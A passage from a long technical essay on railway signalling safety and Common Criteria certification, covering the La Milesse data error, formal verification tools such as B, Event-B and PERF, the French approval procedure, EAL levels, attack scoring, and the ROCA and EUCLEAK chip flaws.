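| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Two people in turn compared the typed file with the paper plans | Both accepted 170 |
| A subcontractor checked the generated data by hand | The subcontractor compared it with the typed file, which was wrong |
| Software checked the final code | It used the data from the subcontractor's check as its reference |
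| Engineers tested the trackside computer in a simulated environment | They tested whether it sent the stored speed, not whether that speed was right |
| Test trains ran on the line | None used this crossover at full speed under this signalling system |

Only the comparison with the paper plans could have revealed the wrong number before the trains ran. The two checkers found 23 and 10 other errors in the data for this computer, so the check wasn't careless in general. A colleague checking other parts of the line noticed the same mistake at both of the other crossovers, but Hitachi had no procedure for passing such discoveries on. One of the checkers told BEA-TT that nobody had thought about the switches, because on high-speed lines "they are all at 170", and that later tests would presumably fill any gaps.

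A test train was supposed to use the crossover in April 2017, but it went straight on for operational reasons, and none of the reports on the run mentioned the change. The safety authority authorised the line the following month, and the error remained in the system for more than two and a half years.

The independent assessor, CERTIFER, had examined Hitachi's data preparation and concluded that it met the SIL 4 requirements. BEA-TT disagreed, because the railway standards require somebody to validate every parameter against the document that set it. Several engineers had told the investigators that it was impossible to test every combination of signalling conditions. BEA-TT accepted this for test trains but rejected it as a general excuse. However many combinations there are, the speed limits form a finite list, and each one appears on a plan.

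After the investigation, CERTIFER's *Evaluation du processus de paramétrage* (2021), a draft instruction for its assessors, called for tests that cover all parameters and go back to the original documents, and told assessors to encourage the use of formal proof tools. Hitachi reported that it had revised its process. It is unclear whether these changes took full effect. EPSF's *Suivi des actions mises en œuvre par les acteurs du système ferroviaire*, the French rail safety authority's list of follow-up actions, shows all four BEA-TT recommendations still open at the end of 2025, with no news from either company since October 2021.

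### Checking data with OVADO

In one of these recommendations, BEA-TT advised Hitachi to study formal methods for its safety demonstrations, particularly for validating large sets of data. RATP had already used formal methods for this purpose. Its laboratory started developing a tool, later called OVADO, to check the trackside data for the automation of line 1. Engineers write the rules that the data must satisfy in the B language, and the tool checks the data against each rule. This is much easier than proving a program, because the number of switches and routes is limited and the tool can check them all.

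In a first trial on data from line 13, OVADO checked 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes, according to CLEARSY's *Data validation in the Railways*. RATP's earlier checking programs had the rules built into their code, so engineers had to redevelop them extensively for each new line. With OVADO, they only have to change the rules. Siemens and the University of Düsseldorf took a similar approach with another tool, ProB, and cut validation time from about six months to minutes.

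These figures come from companies that build or use the tools, but ter Beek and colleagues describe a more telling result from a first test of ProB. Engineers deliberately corrupted the data and expected the tool to find three errors. It found four, and the fourth was a real defect that manual review had missed.

The European standard for railway software treats data validation tools as less dangerous than tools that produce code, because a faulty checker can overlook an error but can't put one into the system. Some companies also have a second, independent tool repeat the check. On line 6 of the Paris metro, RATP used the OVADO tool to generate data for the equipment as well as to check it, according to Systerel (2022), a French company that specialises in formal methods. This use needs stronger safeguards because a fault in the tool can introduce errors into the data.

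A tool of this kind could have caught the error at La Milesse, but only with the right rule. The angle of a switch largely determines how fast a train can take it. On that line, switches with a tangent of 1/21 had a limit of 100 km/h, and those with a tangent of 1/46 had a limit of 170 km/h. If the data had included the angles, a rule linking angle to speed would have flagged the crossover. Otherwise the tool would have needed the plans in digital form, but Hitachi had them on paper. In either case somebody has to think of the rule, so the list of rules is also a specification and can be incomplete.

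### Proofs about the whole system

A railway with correct data and a proved program can still be unsafe if the requirements rest on a wrong idea of how trains behave. In the worked example, the invariant *front* ≤ *limit* compares two numbers in a computer. Suppose the wheels slip, and the computer's value for *front* is 90 when the front of the train is actually at 103. If *limit* is 100, the invariant still holds even though the train is three metres past the limit.

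Event-B, a later method derived from B, lets engineers model the trains, the track and the other equipment along with the software. A model can then include both the train's real position and its calculated one, linked by an explicit assumption, for example that the real front is never more than 5 metres ahead of the calculated front. This assumption and the invariant together imply that the train can be at most 5 metres past *limit*, so *limit* has to be at least 5 metres short of any danger. The slipping train, which was 13 metres ahead of its calculated position, would violate the assumption, and the engineers responsible for measuring position would have to rule out such an error.

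CLEARSY used Event-B in this way for the Flushing line of the New York subway. According to ter Beek and colleagues, CLEARSY's engineers proved that trains would not collide, exceed their speed limits or run over unlocked switches if certain assumptions about the equipment held. The engineers passed these assumptions on to the people responsible for the system. A second New York project used different equipment to set and lock routes, but CLEARSY could reuse much of the model because it left out such details.

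CLEARSY analysed Octys, a radio-based train control system, for RATP. For each safety property, the engineers first wrote down in ordinary language why the system should have it, then turned that argument into a formal proof. This often exposed gaps or unstated assumptions. The proof also let them find the smallest set of assumptions that guarantees the property, which reduces what others have to check on the real equipment.

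The developers of Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system had used B to prove that the trackside controller's software conformed to its specification. They still needed Event-B to establish that the specified algorithm would keep real trains apart. They did this by linking the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculated around them.

It is hard to judge how many dangerous errors such analyses have prevented, because ter Beek and colleagues give no counts for these projects, and one co-author works for CLEARSY, which took part in all of the projects. The assumptions also remain unconfirmed until somebody tests them on the railway, for instance by measuring how far a train's calculated position can drift when its wheels slip.

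## Obtaining approval to carry passengers

A prefect, the state's representative in a department or region, now decides whether to accept the proofs and tests for a French metro as grounds for approval, and can refuse. Prefects are rarely software experts, so they have to rely on examinations by others. The rules on how independent those examiners must be have changed considerably since line 14 opened.

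### Who judged line 14

A laboratory in RATP's engineering department validated line 14 for RATP. The laboratory dates from the SACEM project in the late 1980s, and Blanc and Ordioni put its staff at 25 in 2019. Under the ISO/IEC classification, Matra's separate validation team performed a first-party check and RATP's laboratory performed a second-party one.

The current *Attestation d'accréditation* (2025) from Cofrac, the French accreditation committee, classes RATP as a "type C" inspection body, which means that its inspections for its own organisation or for clients are not third-party inspections. The accreditation recognises the RATP laboratory's competence to carry out in-house safety assessments of electronic signalling and train control, outside the procedure that the law requires.

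No third-party certificate, in today's sense, has been found for line 14's software. The best evidence from the time is *Diagnostic de l'exercice, par les directions départementales de l'équipement, de leur mission* (Villé, 1998), a report to the transport ministry that the state engineer Jacques Villé finished eleven weeks after the line opened. It describes state control that still rested on a 1942 decree, which Villé calls obsolete. A draft replacement would have required a specialised body, separate from the designer and the builder, to check every new line, but nobody knew when it would come into force. Meanwhile, two 1991 circulars directed the state's control services to look mainly at companies' quality assurance and to bring in outside experts when necessary.

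The control service for the Paris region had more staff for this work than any other in France. In Villé's survey, it still reported difficulty deciding which certificates and expert reports to demand for a new line, judging whether they were sufficient, and assessing the standards behind them. It pressed the ministry for technical support. Its answers concerned metros and trams in general, so they don't prove that it struggled with line 14, but line 14 was the only automatic metro line in its area.

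Two outside bodies, CERTIFER and the research institute INRETS, might have filled the gap. CERTIFER was new in 1998, and its purpose was to certify high-speed trains under a European directive. RATP had founded it with INRETS and the national railways, and CERTIFER expected to borrow most of its checkers from these three. INRETS is the likelier candidate, because it had long advised the ministry, sat on many safety commissions and was well regarded for evaluating train control systems. But Villé doesn't say that INRETS examined line 14, and it would not have been a complete outsider, since it had helped to pay for Atelier B.

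Villé says that the real specialists were few and belonged to a small group of companies. People also moved between these companies. For example, Boulanger reported on line 14 for RATP and later presented the same validation in slides under CERTIFER's name.

Line 14 is therefore a precedent for a thorough examination by an expert customer, followed by a decision from an authority that was poorly equipped to repeat that examination. This process counts as certification only in the looser sense, not in the ISO/IEC sense.

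### The safety files

Villé advised the ministry to put a team of three inside its ski-lift inspectorate, which already had 13 engineers and experience of approving outside checkers. Independent bodies approved by the state would do the detailed checks. Today's system follows this plan closely. The ski-lift service has become the STRMTG, the technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The rules are in the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), a decree on the safety of metros, trams and similar systems.

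The decree requires a new or altered system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, allowing for progress in good practice, or as safe as systems already in service that do a comparable job. It sets no failure rate. The transport authority has to show that the system meets this requirement in a series of files, which in the Paris region Île-de-France Mobilités submits to the regional prefect.

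| File | When the transport authority submits it | What the prefect does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety definition file | At the start, for a new line or an extension | Gives an opinion |
| Preliminary safety file | Before construction | Approves or refuses |
| Safety file | Before passengers travel | Authorises or refuses |
| As-built safety file | Within a year of opening, if the prefect asks for it | Gives an opinion |

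The definition file describes the project and its main risks. The preliminary file adds a risk analysis, the planned safeguards and a test programme. By approving it, the prefect also approves the list of technical rules that the project will follow, so the parties settle what counts as good practice before construction begins. The safety file must show, with test results, that the finished system meets the commitments in the preliminary file and any conditions the prefect added. A project that concerns only vehicles needs two files, one at the start of detailed design and one before the first vehicle enters service.

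If the prefect doesn't answer within three months of receiving a complete preliminary file or safety file, the file is considered rejected, so a line can't open without explicit approval. Until the prefect authorises the line to open, trains may run only for tests and may not carry passengers, even for a publicity event.

### Assessors and officials

The preliminary file and the safety file must each come with a report from an *organisme qualifié*, a qualified assessor. The assessor follows the project during construction, attests that the result matches the preliminary file, and evaluates any changes since then. The transport authority must explain in the safety file how it dealt with the assessor's criticisms.

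An assessor needs either accreditation from the national accreditation body or five-year approval from the director of the STRMTG. This approval goes to a company, but it names the individuals who may sign reports and the technical fields they cover. STRMTG (2026) lists 14 approved companies, including CERTIFER, Bureau Veritas and Systerel.

Article 16 of the Premier ministre's decree sets two tests of independence:

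- The assessor must be independent of the project's owner, the engineering firm that directs the work, the manufacturer and the operator. If the authorisation concerns only one subsystem, the assessor has to be independent only with regard to that subsystem.
- Nobody may assess a system or subsystem that they helped to design, build or operate in the previous five years.

These tests apply project by project. Villé noted in 1998 that the engineering company SYSTRA was not independent when it was directing a project. SYSTRA is now on the approved list and can assess others' projects. RATP, as operator, can't be the legal assessor of its own metro. Its laboratory still examines the software, which Blanc and Ordioni describe as company policy, distinct from the legally required work of the independent assessor and the state authority.

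One remaining weakness is that the transport authority chooses the assessor. Villé also thought that applicants should normally pay for the assessment. An assessor who hopes for the next contract has some reason not to be difficult, and article 16 covers involvement in the project, not this kind of dependence. The state does have some control over approved assessors, since the STRMTG can suspend or withdraw their approval and ministry staff can demand documents and attend their meetings. Independence doesn't guarantee a good assessment, as CERTIFER's acceptance of the data preparation for La Milesse showed.

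The state's own examination is fairly light. *Rapport d'activité 2024* (Latouche Bachelard and Noël, 2025) describes the STRMTG office for the Paris region and north-western France, which gives the prefect's staff a technical opinion on each file. In 2024 the office referred 42 questions to STRMTG headquarters. It had 11 posts, fewer than ten of them filled on average, for 111 systems in service and 88 projects. With about nine projects per person, as well as the systems in service to supervise, the office can't repeat the assessors' work. Villé never intended it to, since he wanted the state to have others do the checking.

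### When a change reopens approval

An authorisation covers the system as described in its safety file. The transport authority needs a new authorisation after a "substantial modification", which is one that alters the safety demonstration in that file. For older systems that have no safety file, a modification is substantial if it noticeably affects the safety functions or requires new technology.

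Under this definition, the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is substantial. Changing one constant in the braking software could undermine the safety demonstration, while replacing every seat on a train may not affect it. Latouche Bachelard and Noël count 88 projects for 2024, of which 69 were substantial modifications.

In a recent example from Line 14, the official bulletin for 7 August 2025, *Recueil des actes administratifs spécial N°IDF-014-2025-08* (Préfecture de la région d'Île-de-France, 2025), lists an order that authorises a single new function, "prise en charge simplifiée" (roughly, simplified takeover), on the line's eight-car trains.

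*Acquisition ou modification de véhicules* (2017), the STRMTG's guide to the procedure for vehicles, provides for an "intention file", in which the applicant argues that a change is not substantial. This file is compulsory when an operator orders more vehicles of an approved design. It must list every difference from the approved vehicle and every way the old design falls short of rules introduced since. It must also describe a "second look", in which somebody else checks how the applicant found the differences and why they are acceptable. If the second look isn't independent enough, the STRMTG can demand a qualified assessor. If the STRMTG finds the change substantial, the full procedure applies.

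For conventional software, engineers can often show which functions a change affects. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any image, so evidence about the old version, such as a measured error rate, would not automatically apply to the new one. Each retraining would therefore probably be a substantial modification.

### What the standards ask for at SIL 4

The decree leaves the technical detail to the rules that the prefect approves with the preliminary file. For train control, these usually include two European standards. One of these, EN 50129, applies to electronic signalling systems. It requires the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, to cover quality management, safety management and the technical evidence. At SIL 4, the safety case must also show that no single random hardware fault can make the system dangerous.

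EN 50128, which covers software, requires a documented development process in which the people who write the software don't also verify or validate it. Its tables grade techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), for example as "recommended", "highly recommended" or "mandatory". Formal methods are highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

A developer may leave out a "highly recommended" technique but has to put the reason, or the alternative, in writing, and the assessor can reject the explanation. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety, likewise reads the standard as allowing processes based entirely on tests. A supplier can therefore reach SIL 4 without formal proof, as Hitachi did with its equipment at La Milesse.

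EN 50716, which ter Beek and colleagues describe as recently adopted, replaces EN 50128 and also covers software on board trains. It keeps the graded tables. The changeover will take time. RATP's accreditation, which runs to the end of 2029, still refers to EN 50128.

### Certifying the tools

A developer who relies on tools instead of people has to justify trusting them. EN 50128 puts tools into three classes according to the harm that a fault in them could do:

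| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the running program | A text editor used for requirements |
| T2 | Hide an error | A test tool or a prover |
| T3 | Put an error into the program | A compiler or a code translator |

Higher classes require more evidence. Atelier B belongs to more than one class by these definitions, since it contains both a prover and translators.

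The class matters because confidence in a tool can make other work unnecessary. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, explains that proof replaces unit tests only if a qualified translator generates the code. His company could not use one for a platform-door controller on line 13. The program ran on a certified industrial computer from Siemens, and the certificate applied only if programmers entered the code through the manufacturer's graphical interface. This ruled out automatic translation, so the engineers had to test the code in the usual way even though they had proved the model.

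Approval of the same project involved a 300-page safety case and another 600 pages of development documents, though its B models came to only 3,500 lines, a thirtieth of line 14's. The safety case included estimates of how often outside disturbances would upset the sensors, which RATP checked during an eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains. If the disturbances had been more frequent than estimated, the company would have had to redesign the controller.

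Lecomte writes that French authorities call a system "certified" if it conforms to its specification, whether or not it works properly, and "qualified" if it is "certified and working". This distinction is relevant to the 400 criticisms that RATP made of line 14's specifications.

### Why RATP could no longer require B

After line 14, RATP wanted proof for its other lines too. But when it began modernising the metro in the early 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used the B method. European procurement law requires public buyers to keep competition open, and a tender that demanded B would have excluded all other suppliers.

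RATP's lawyers and engineers tried a compromise. According to Bonvoisin, tender documents asked bidders to prove safety either with B or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity", and bidders had to demonstrate the equivalence. In the terms of the first section, RATP had moved from a design standard towards a performance standard. But nobody had defined a measure of proving capacity, so equivalence was hard to establish or deny. Blanc and Ordioni write that RATP had to remove this clause too. Bonvoisin doesn't mention a removal, and neither account gives a date, so RATP may have used the clause for some years before removing it.

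Some suppliers then chose "semi-formal" methods such as SCADE, a graphical language with a precise mathematical meaning. A tool can check a SCADE design for certain errors and generate code from it, but the method doesn't include a proof that the program is safe. RATP responded by commissioning Prover Certifier, a toolkit that can prove properties of a finished program. It gave the toolkit to Ansaldo for the trackside controller of line 3 and to Thales for the computers that set routes on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Neither supplier had to change how it developed software.

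### PERF

In 2010 RATP began doing such proofs itself as part of its own assessment. It called the method PERF, for "Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model".

RATP's earlier assessments of B software had followed the developer's work more closely. For the automation of line 1, whose software Siemens wrote in B, RATP hired CLEARSY in 2009 to reread the models and the Ada code, check the added proof rules, review the tests and run the proofs again. This guards against a careless or dishonest developer, but less well against a fault in the prover, because CLEARSY repeated the proofs with Atelier B, its own product. CLEARSY was also still proving the properties that Siemens had chosen.

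With PERF, the assessor chooses the properties. A tool translates the supplier's program into HLL, a language for describing how a system's state changes from one cycle to the next. RATP's engineers add the safety properties and the assumptions they make about the program's environment, such as which messages a train can send. For each property, a proof engine then proves that the program satisfies it, finds a counterexample showing how the program could violate it, or reaches no verdict.

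The last outcome is common. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 2 in every cycle and returns to 0 after reaching 10, and the property to prove is that its value is never 7. As with an invariant in B, the engine checks that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds in one cycle it also holds in the next. The first check succeeds. The second fails because a value of 5 satisfies the property but leads to 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the property doesn't rule it out. An engineer can fix this by adding the lemma "the value is even", which passes both checks and excludes both 5 and 7. In a program with thousands of variables, finding the right lemma takes considerable skill.

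Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF up to 2016 revealed unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed, in time for the suppliers to correct them before the equipment entered service. This is a strong result, but he doesn't say how many bugs there were or describe any, and the report comes from the organisation that invented the method. The result isn't evidence against B. Blanc and Ordioni's charts list the two projects he names, the on-board controller of line 5 and the train control system of line 13, under SCADE and handwritten C, and in 2019 the translator from B to HLL was still the subject of a doctoral thesis. PERF exposed the weakness of testing, much as the experts had done by hand with SACEM.

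Bonvoisin is more guarded about cost than some of B's supporters. The first use on a project costs as much as conventional validation, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings come with later versions of the software, when RATP can rerun the same proofs on the changed program. He puts the overall reduction in validation work at roughly 25%, presumably over several versions, since the first one saves nothing.

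PERF also has limits. Blanc and Ordioni found handwritten C and Ada hard to translate, and some proofs run on servers with a terabyte of memory. They also warn against hidden assumptions in the properties and tell engineers to be suspicious of proofs that finish too quickly. For example, if someone accidentally assumes that no train ever sends a message, the engine will easily prove that the program handles every message safely.

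With this method, an assessor can still prove a property of a program without the developer's cooperation in writing it, which line 14's validators could not do. RATP needs the code and a precise statement of what the code must never do. For a train controller, it can write that statement in terms of positions, speeds and switches.

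## Taking a product through a Common Criteria evaluation

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer chooses most of the claims, and a laboratory tests them, partly by attacking the product. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the procedure for the EUCC, the European Union's version of the scheme. The EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the member states' own Common Criteria schemes. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the EUCC as voluntary.

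### Fixing the claims

The developer starts by defining the Target of Evaluation, which can be a whole product or part of one. For a payment card, it could be the chip alone, the chip with its operating system, or the complete card with the bank's application. The certificate must state what the target includes. The developer also promises that the units it sells as certified will be identical to the one evaluated.

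The next step is to write the Security Target. For a firewall, this document might list the threat that somebody on the internet reaches a computer inside the company, and a matching requirement that the firewall drop every message that no rule allows. It might also include the assumption that the firewall is in a locked room, so the laboratory can disregard attacks that involve opening the case. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, expressly lets them set aside a weakness that the product's surroundings make unexploitable.

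A certificate can lose much of its value if its assumptions don't match how the product is used. In 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate, with additions, for Windows 2000. The claims came from a Protection Profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected at the time that these assumptions hardly described a computer connected to the internet. The certificate was accurate, but few buyers would have read the assumptions.

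A good Protection Profile limits this problem, because someone other than the developer has chosen the threats and requirements. Profiles exist for passports, payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. Under the EUCC, a Protection Profile can itself be certified, but only by a public body or by a certifier that the national authority has approved for that profile. Some profiles require "exact conformance", which means developers cannot add or omit requirements.

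### The laboratory, the certifier and the bill

The developer gives the laboratory the user guidance, design documents and test results, and at higher levels the source code. At most levels, the laboratory repeats a sample of the developer's tests and adds its own. The evaluators' manual advises testing functions that are complex, important for security or thinly tested, and unusual features that are heavily marketed. The laboratory must record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result.

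The laboratory then reports to a certification body, which must operate independently of the laboratory but need not be a government agency. The certification body checks the report against the evidence and issues a certificate, normally valid for no more than five years. It also publishes a report that states the assumptions. The EUCC doesn't allow developers to assess their own products.

The developer, or another sponsor, hires and pays the laboratory. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued for years that this encourages developers to look for a lenient laboratory and laboratories to be lenient. French metro assessors have a similar conflict of interest, since the transport authority chooses them.

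The EUCC requires laboratories to be accredited, and those working at the scheme's higher level also need authorisation. Peers assess the certifiers at that level at least every five years, and can interview a laboratory's evaluators as part of the assessment. These checks are probably better at detecting incompetence than reluctance. A reviewer can see from a report whether the laboratory carried out its tests properly, but will find it much harder to notice a promising attack that nobody tried.

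Other countries recognise certificates through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Since 2014 it has generally covered only evaluations up to EAL2 or against Protection Profiles that the members developed together. The arrangement therefore does not oblige an American agency to accept the additional findings behind a French EAL6 certificate. The EUCC provides for separate agreements with non-EU countries. For an agreement to cover the EUCC's higher level, the other country must have a public certification authority and take part in joint peer assessments.

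### From EAL1 to EAL7

Common Criteria (2022), the part of the standard that defines the evaluation assurance levels, requires more evidence and resistance to stronger attackers from one level to the next.

| Level | Main addition to the evidence | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Laboratory tests the product against its documentation | No rated attacker; search for known weaknesses |
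| EAL2 | Basic design and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller design and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Source code and modular design | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and formal high-level design | High |

"Semi-formal" means written in a notation with fixed rules, such as a state diagram, but without mathematical proof. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level at which upgrading an existing product is likely to make economic sense. Formal models are required from EAL6. At EAL7 the laboratory must also confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a sample.

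Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof of the code. Only three of its 26 components contain anything formal: the policy model, the functional specification and the high-level design. Evaluators check the step from design to source code through documents and tests. The B proofs for line 14 went further, down to a program that a tool could translate directly into Ada.

A developer may also add components to a level, such as a formal policy model. The plus sign in "EAL5+" means that the developer added components but doesn't identify them, so two EAL5+ certificates can rest on quite different evidence.

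The EUCC instead groups products by how thoroughly the laboratory searched for weaknesses, using five grades. Products at the lower two grades receive a "substantial" certificate, and those at the upper three receive a "high" one. EAL4 already requires the third grade, so EAL4 and EAL7 products both count as "high".

### A memory policy in B

B Method's *Security Policy*, a tutorial, models the access rules of a smart card intended for EAL5+. A process on the card runs in either user or supervisor mode. It can request read, write or execute access to a memory cell, which the card grants or refuses. Under one rule, only a supervisor process may read secure ROM, a protected part of the permanent memory.

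A simplified version needs four variables: *mode*, *operation*, *cell* and *result*. They describe the current request and the card's answer. The invariant is:

if *result* = GRANTED and *operation* = READ and *type*(*cell*) = SECURE, then *mode* = SUPERVISOR

Suppose the operation *request* stores the details of a new request and sets *result* as follows:

- NOT GRANTED, if the request is to read a secure cell in user mode
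- GRANTED, in every other case

This operation preserves the invariant. Its first line refuses any user-mode request to read a secure cell, so if the operation has granted a request to read one, *mode* must be SUPERVISOR, the only other mode.

Now add an operation called *leave*, which a supervisor process uses when it has finished its work:

*mode* := USER

A reviewer could easily miss the error in *leave*, because it grants nothing and reads nothing. Suppose the card has just allowed a supervisor process to read a secure cell. After *leave*, the mode is USER, but *result* is still GRANTED and the other two variables still describe a read of secure memory, which violates the invariant. A prover would fail to prove the obligation for *leave*, and the engineer would find that the permission remained after the privilege that justified it had ended. Making *leave* set *result* to NOT GRANTED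 at the same time as it changes the mode fixes the error.

The corrected model still permits a leak. A supervisor process could read a key from secure ROM and copy it to ordinary memory, where a user process could read it. The invariant would still hold, because no user process reads a secure cell. Preventing this leak would require the policy to restrict where information may flow as well as who may read which cell.

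### France's Note 12

The developer decides which policies to model, so somebody has to judge whether the choice is good enough. France's rules for this are in Note 12, *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), from the DCSSI, then the government's information security directorate. The current agency, ANSSI, replaced it in 2009.

The note separates a product's behaviour from the objectives it should achieve. In the memory example, *request* is behaviour and the invariant is an objective. The developer must express both mathematically and prove that the behaviour meets the objectives. The developer gives the laboratory the model, the proofs and a document that links the model to the Security Target and to the product's specification, and must also list and justify every assumption used in the proofs.

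The laboratory first researches the proof method and its known pitfalls. It then checks the proofs with the developer's tools and reads any written by hand. It also checks that the assumptions are consistent with each other, because contradictory assumptions make it possible to prove anything, including that an insecure card is secure.

The most useful rule requires the laboratory to draw up its own ideal list of properties and compare it with the developer's. The developer then has to justify what it left out. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, which was new at the time, gave laboratories no criterion for criticising the selection of policies, but the DCSSI kept this check in the French scheme.

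The certification body settles disagreements and may accept a model that the laboratory considers too weak. It can compare the model with those it accepted in earlier evaluations. It can also consider the cost to the developer, provided that the developer commits to doing better next time. This discretion makes the procedure workable, since an ideal model might be unaffordable, but it also means there is no fixed minimum for what counts as "formally modelled". The note's only claim for the work is that it increases confidence that the product meets "certain of its security objectives".

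### The Java Card evaluation

The best-known use of formal methods in such an evaluation is for a Java Card product from the card maker Gemalto. A Java Card runs small programs called applets, which can come from different companies. A bank's applet and a transport operator's may share a card, and the card's system software has to keep each from reading the other's data.

Chetali and Nguyen's *Industrial Use of Formal Methods for a High-Level Security Evaluation* (2008) describes how Gemalto used formal methods in designing and implementing the system's security functions. The engineers used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of the proofs its users construct. They built a series of increasingly concrete models, as in B, and used them to prove that the implementation achieves the objectives in the security specification. This is more than the 2022 definition of EAL7 requires.

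Chetali and Nguyen call the result the first certification of a commercial Java Card product to include all the formal assurances needed for the highest level, EAL7. This is a narrower claim than an EAL7 certificate for the card, because the formal components are only a small part of EAL7. The proofs also concern software and can't establish how a chip behaves when an attacker disturbs its power supply or shines a laser on it, so laboratories have to test resistance to such attacks physically.

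The Dutch company Fox-IT has held an EAL7+ certificate for a much simpler product, a data diode. It connects two networks by an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so that data can travel in only one direction. The diode fits the standard's description of EAL7 as practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". A Java Card system has far more functions, so Gemalto's proofs are more impressive, but it is also harder to know whether the engineers proved all the properties that matter.

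Formal policy models have since become a normal part of certifying chips and Java Cards. When the EUCC moved to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, the Commission had to make transitional arrangements for them because the Protection Profiles for these products had not yet been updated to match the new rules.

### Scoring an attack

At every level, the laboratory also looks for ways to defeat the product. Evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, and from EAL2 upwards they also analyse the design documents for new ones. They list the weaknesses that could matter in the product's intended environment and try to exploit them. If an attack works, they calculate its "attack potential", a score for the effort and resources an attacker would need to carry it out.

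The general table in the evaluators' manual, given here as in version 3.1, awards points for five factors. Suppose the laboratory finds a way to extract the administrator's password from a firewall:

| Factor | In this attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | A document shared only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 1 |
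| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | 14 |

An attacker with basic potential could succeed with an attack that scores below 10. Attacks that score 10 to 13 require enhanced-basic potential, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high. The firewall attack scores 14, so it requires moderate potential. The firewall would pass at EAL4, where a product only has to resist attackers with enhanced-basic potential, but fail at EAL5, where it has to resist those with moderate potential.

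The score can drop without any change to the firewall. If somebody leaks the confidential document, knowledge of the product no longer adds points, the total drops to 11, and the firewall fails at EAL4. If a hacker then publishes a program that lets anyone with moderate skill carry out the attack within a day, the score drops to 4 (3 points for skill and 1 for access), and the firewall would fail even at EAL2.

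The points are agreed judgements, not measurements. A month's work and the use of specialised equipment both score 4, but no experiment shows that they deter attackers equally. The score isn't a probability of attack either. However, scoring makes evaluators state their assumptions, which another laboratory can dispute more easily than a bare verdict of "secure".

Smart cards have a separate method. It draws heavily on the general manual but uses different tables and values, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry body for secure chips. Evaluators rate the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This is useful because a laboratory might spend months discovering an attack that criminals can then repeat in an hour. A talk at the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012) lists the factors in the rating, which include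 the number of cards the attacker needs, since an attack may destroy many of them.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

In October 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in Brno disclosed that a software library for Infineon's security chips generated weak RSA keys. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find them from the public key can impersonate the owner. The flaw, called ROCA, affected chips with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

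To save time, the library built its primes according to the formula

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are chosen at random. The formula severely restricts the possible primes. A large random prime can leave any remainder from 1 to 36 when divided by 37, for example, but one from this library always leaves 1, 10 or 26. The product of two such primes also leaves 1, 10 or 26, and the public key contains this product. By repeating the check with other small primes, the researchers could recognise a vulnerable key almost instantly. They put the worst-case cost of breaking a 2048-bit key at $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing.

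Ordinary functional testing would not have revealed the flaw, because the numbers were prime and the keys worked. But evaluators at EAL5 receive the design and source code, while the researchers found the pattern by studying keys, so the novelty of the attack is a weak excuse for the certificates. A partial defence is that German certification reports of the period carried a standard statement that the procedure had not rated the strength of cryptographic algorithms. This again makes the certificates accurate but less useful than buyers would expect.

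A later case suggests that ROCA wasn't an isolated failure. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers secret keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions during a calculation. According to Roche, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. EUCLEAK is much less practical than ROCA because the attacker needs the device itself, expert knowledge and laboratory equipment, but the upper levels of evaluation are supposed to cover such attackers.

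Defenders of the scheme can reply that certified chips withstand many attacks that would defeat ordinary ones, and that nobody hears about the flaws laboratories find before certification. Both points are plausible, but the second also makes the benefit of evaluation hard to measure. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American scheme in 2006 and criticised its lack of performance measures of how effective evaluation was.

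### Cost, paperwork and the 2022 edition

Developers have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive, and that much of the money goes on writing documents for evaluators instead of improving the product. In response, the American scheme largely replaced the levels with Protection Profiles that prescribe specific tests. This makes evaluations quicker and easier to compare, although a laboratory that follows a fixed list may be less likely to find an unexpected attack.

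The change to the 2022 edition has added to the paperwork. CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) ended most new evaluations under version 3.1 on 30 June 2024. Evaluations against exact-conformance profiles could still start under that version until the end of 2025, and Security Targets written for the 2022 edition may use older Protection Profiles until the end of 2027. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, found that the replacement profiles were late, so it decided to accept applications under certain old profiles until six months after the new ones appear.

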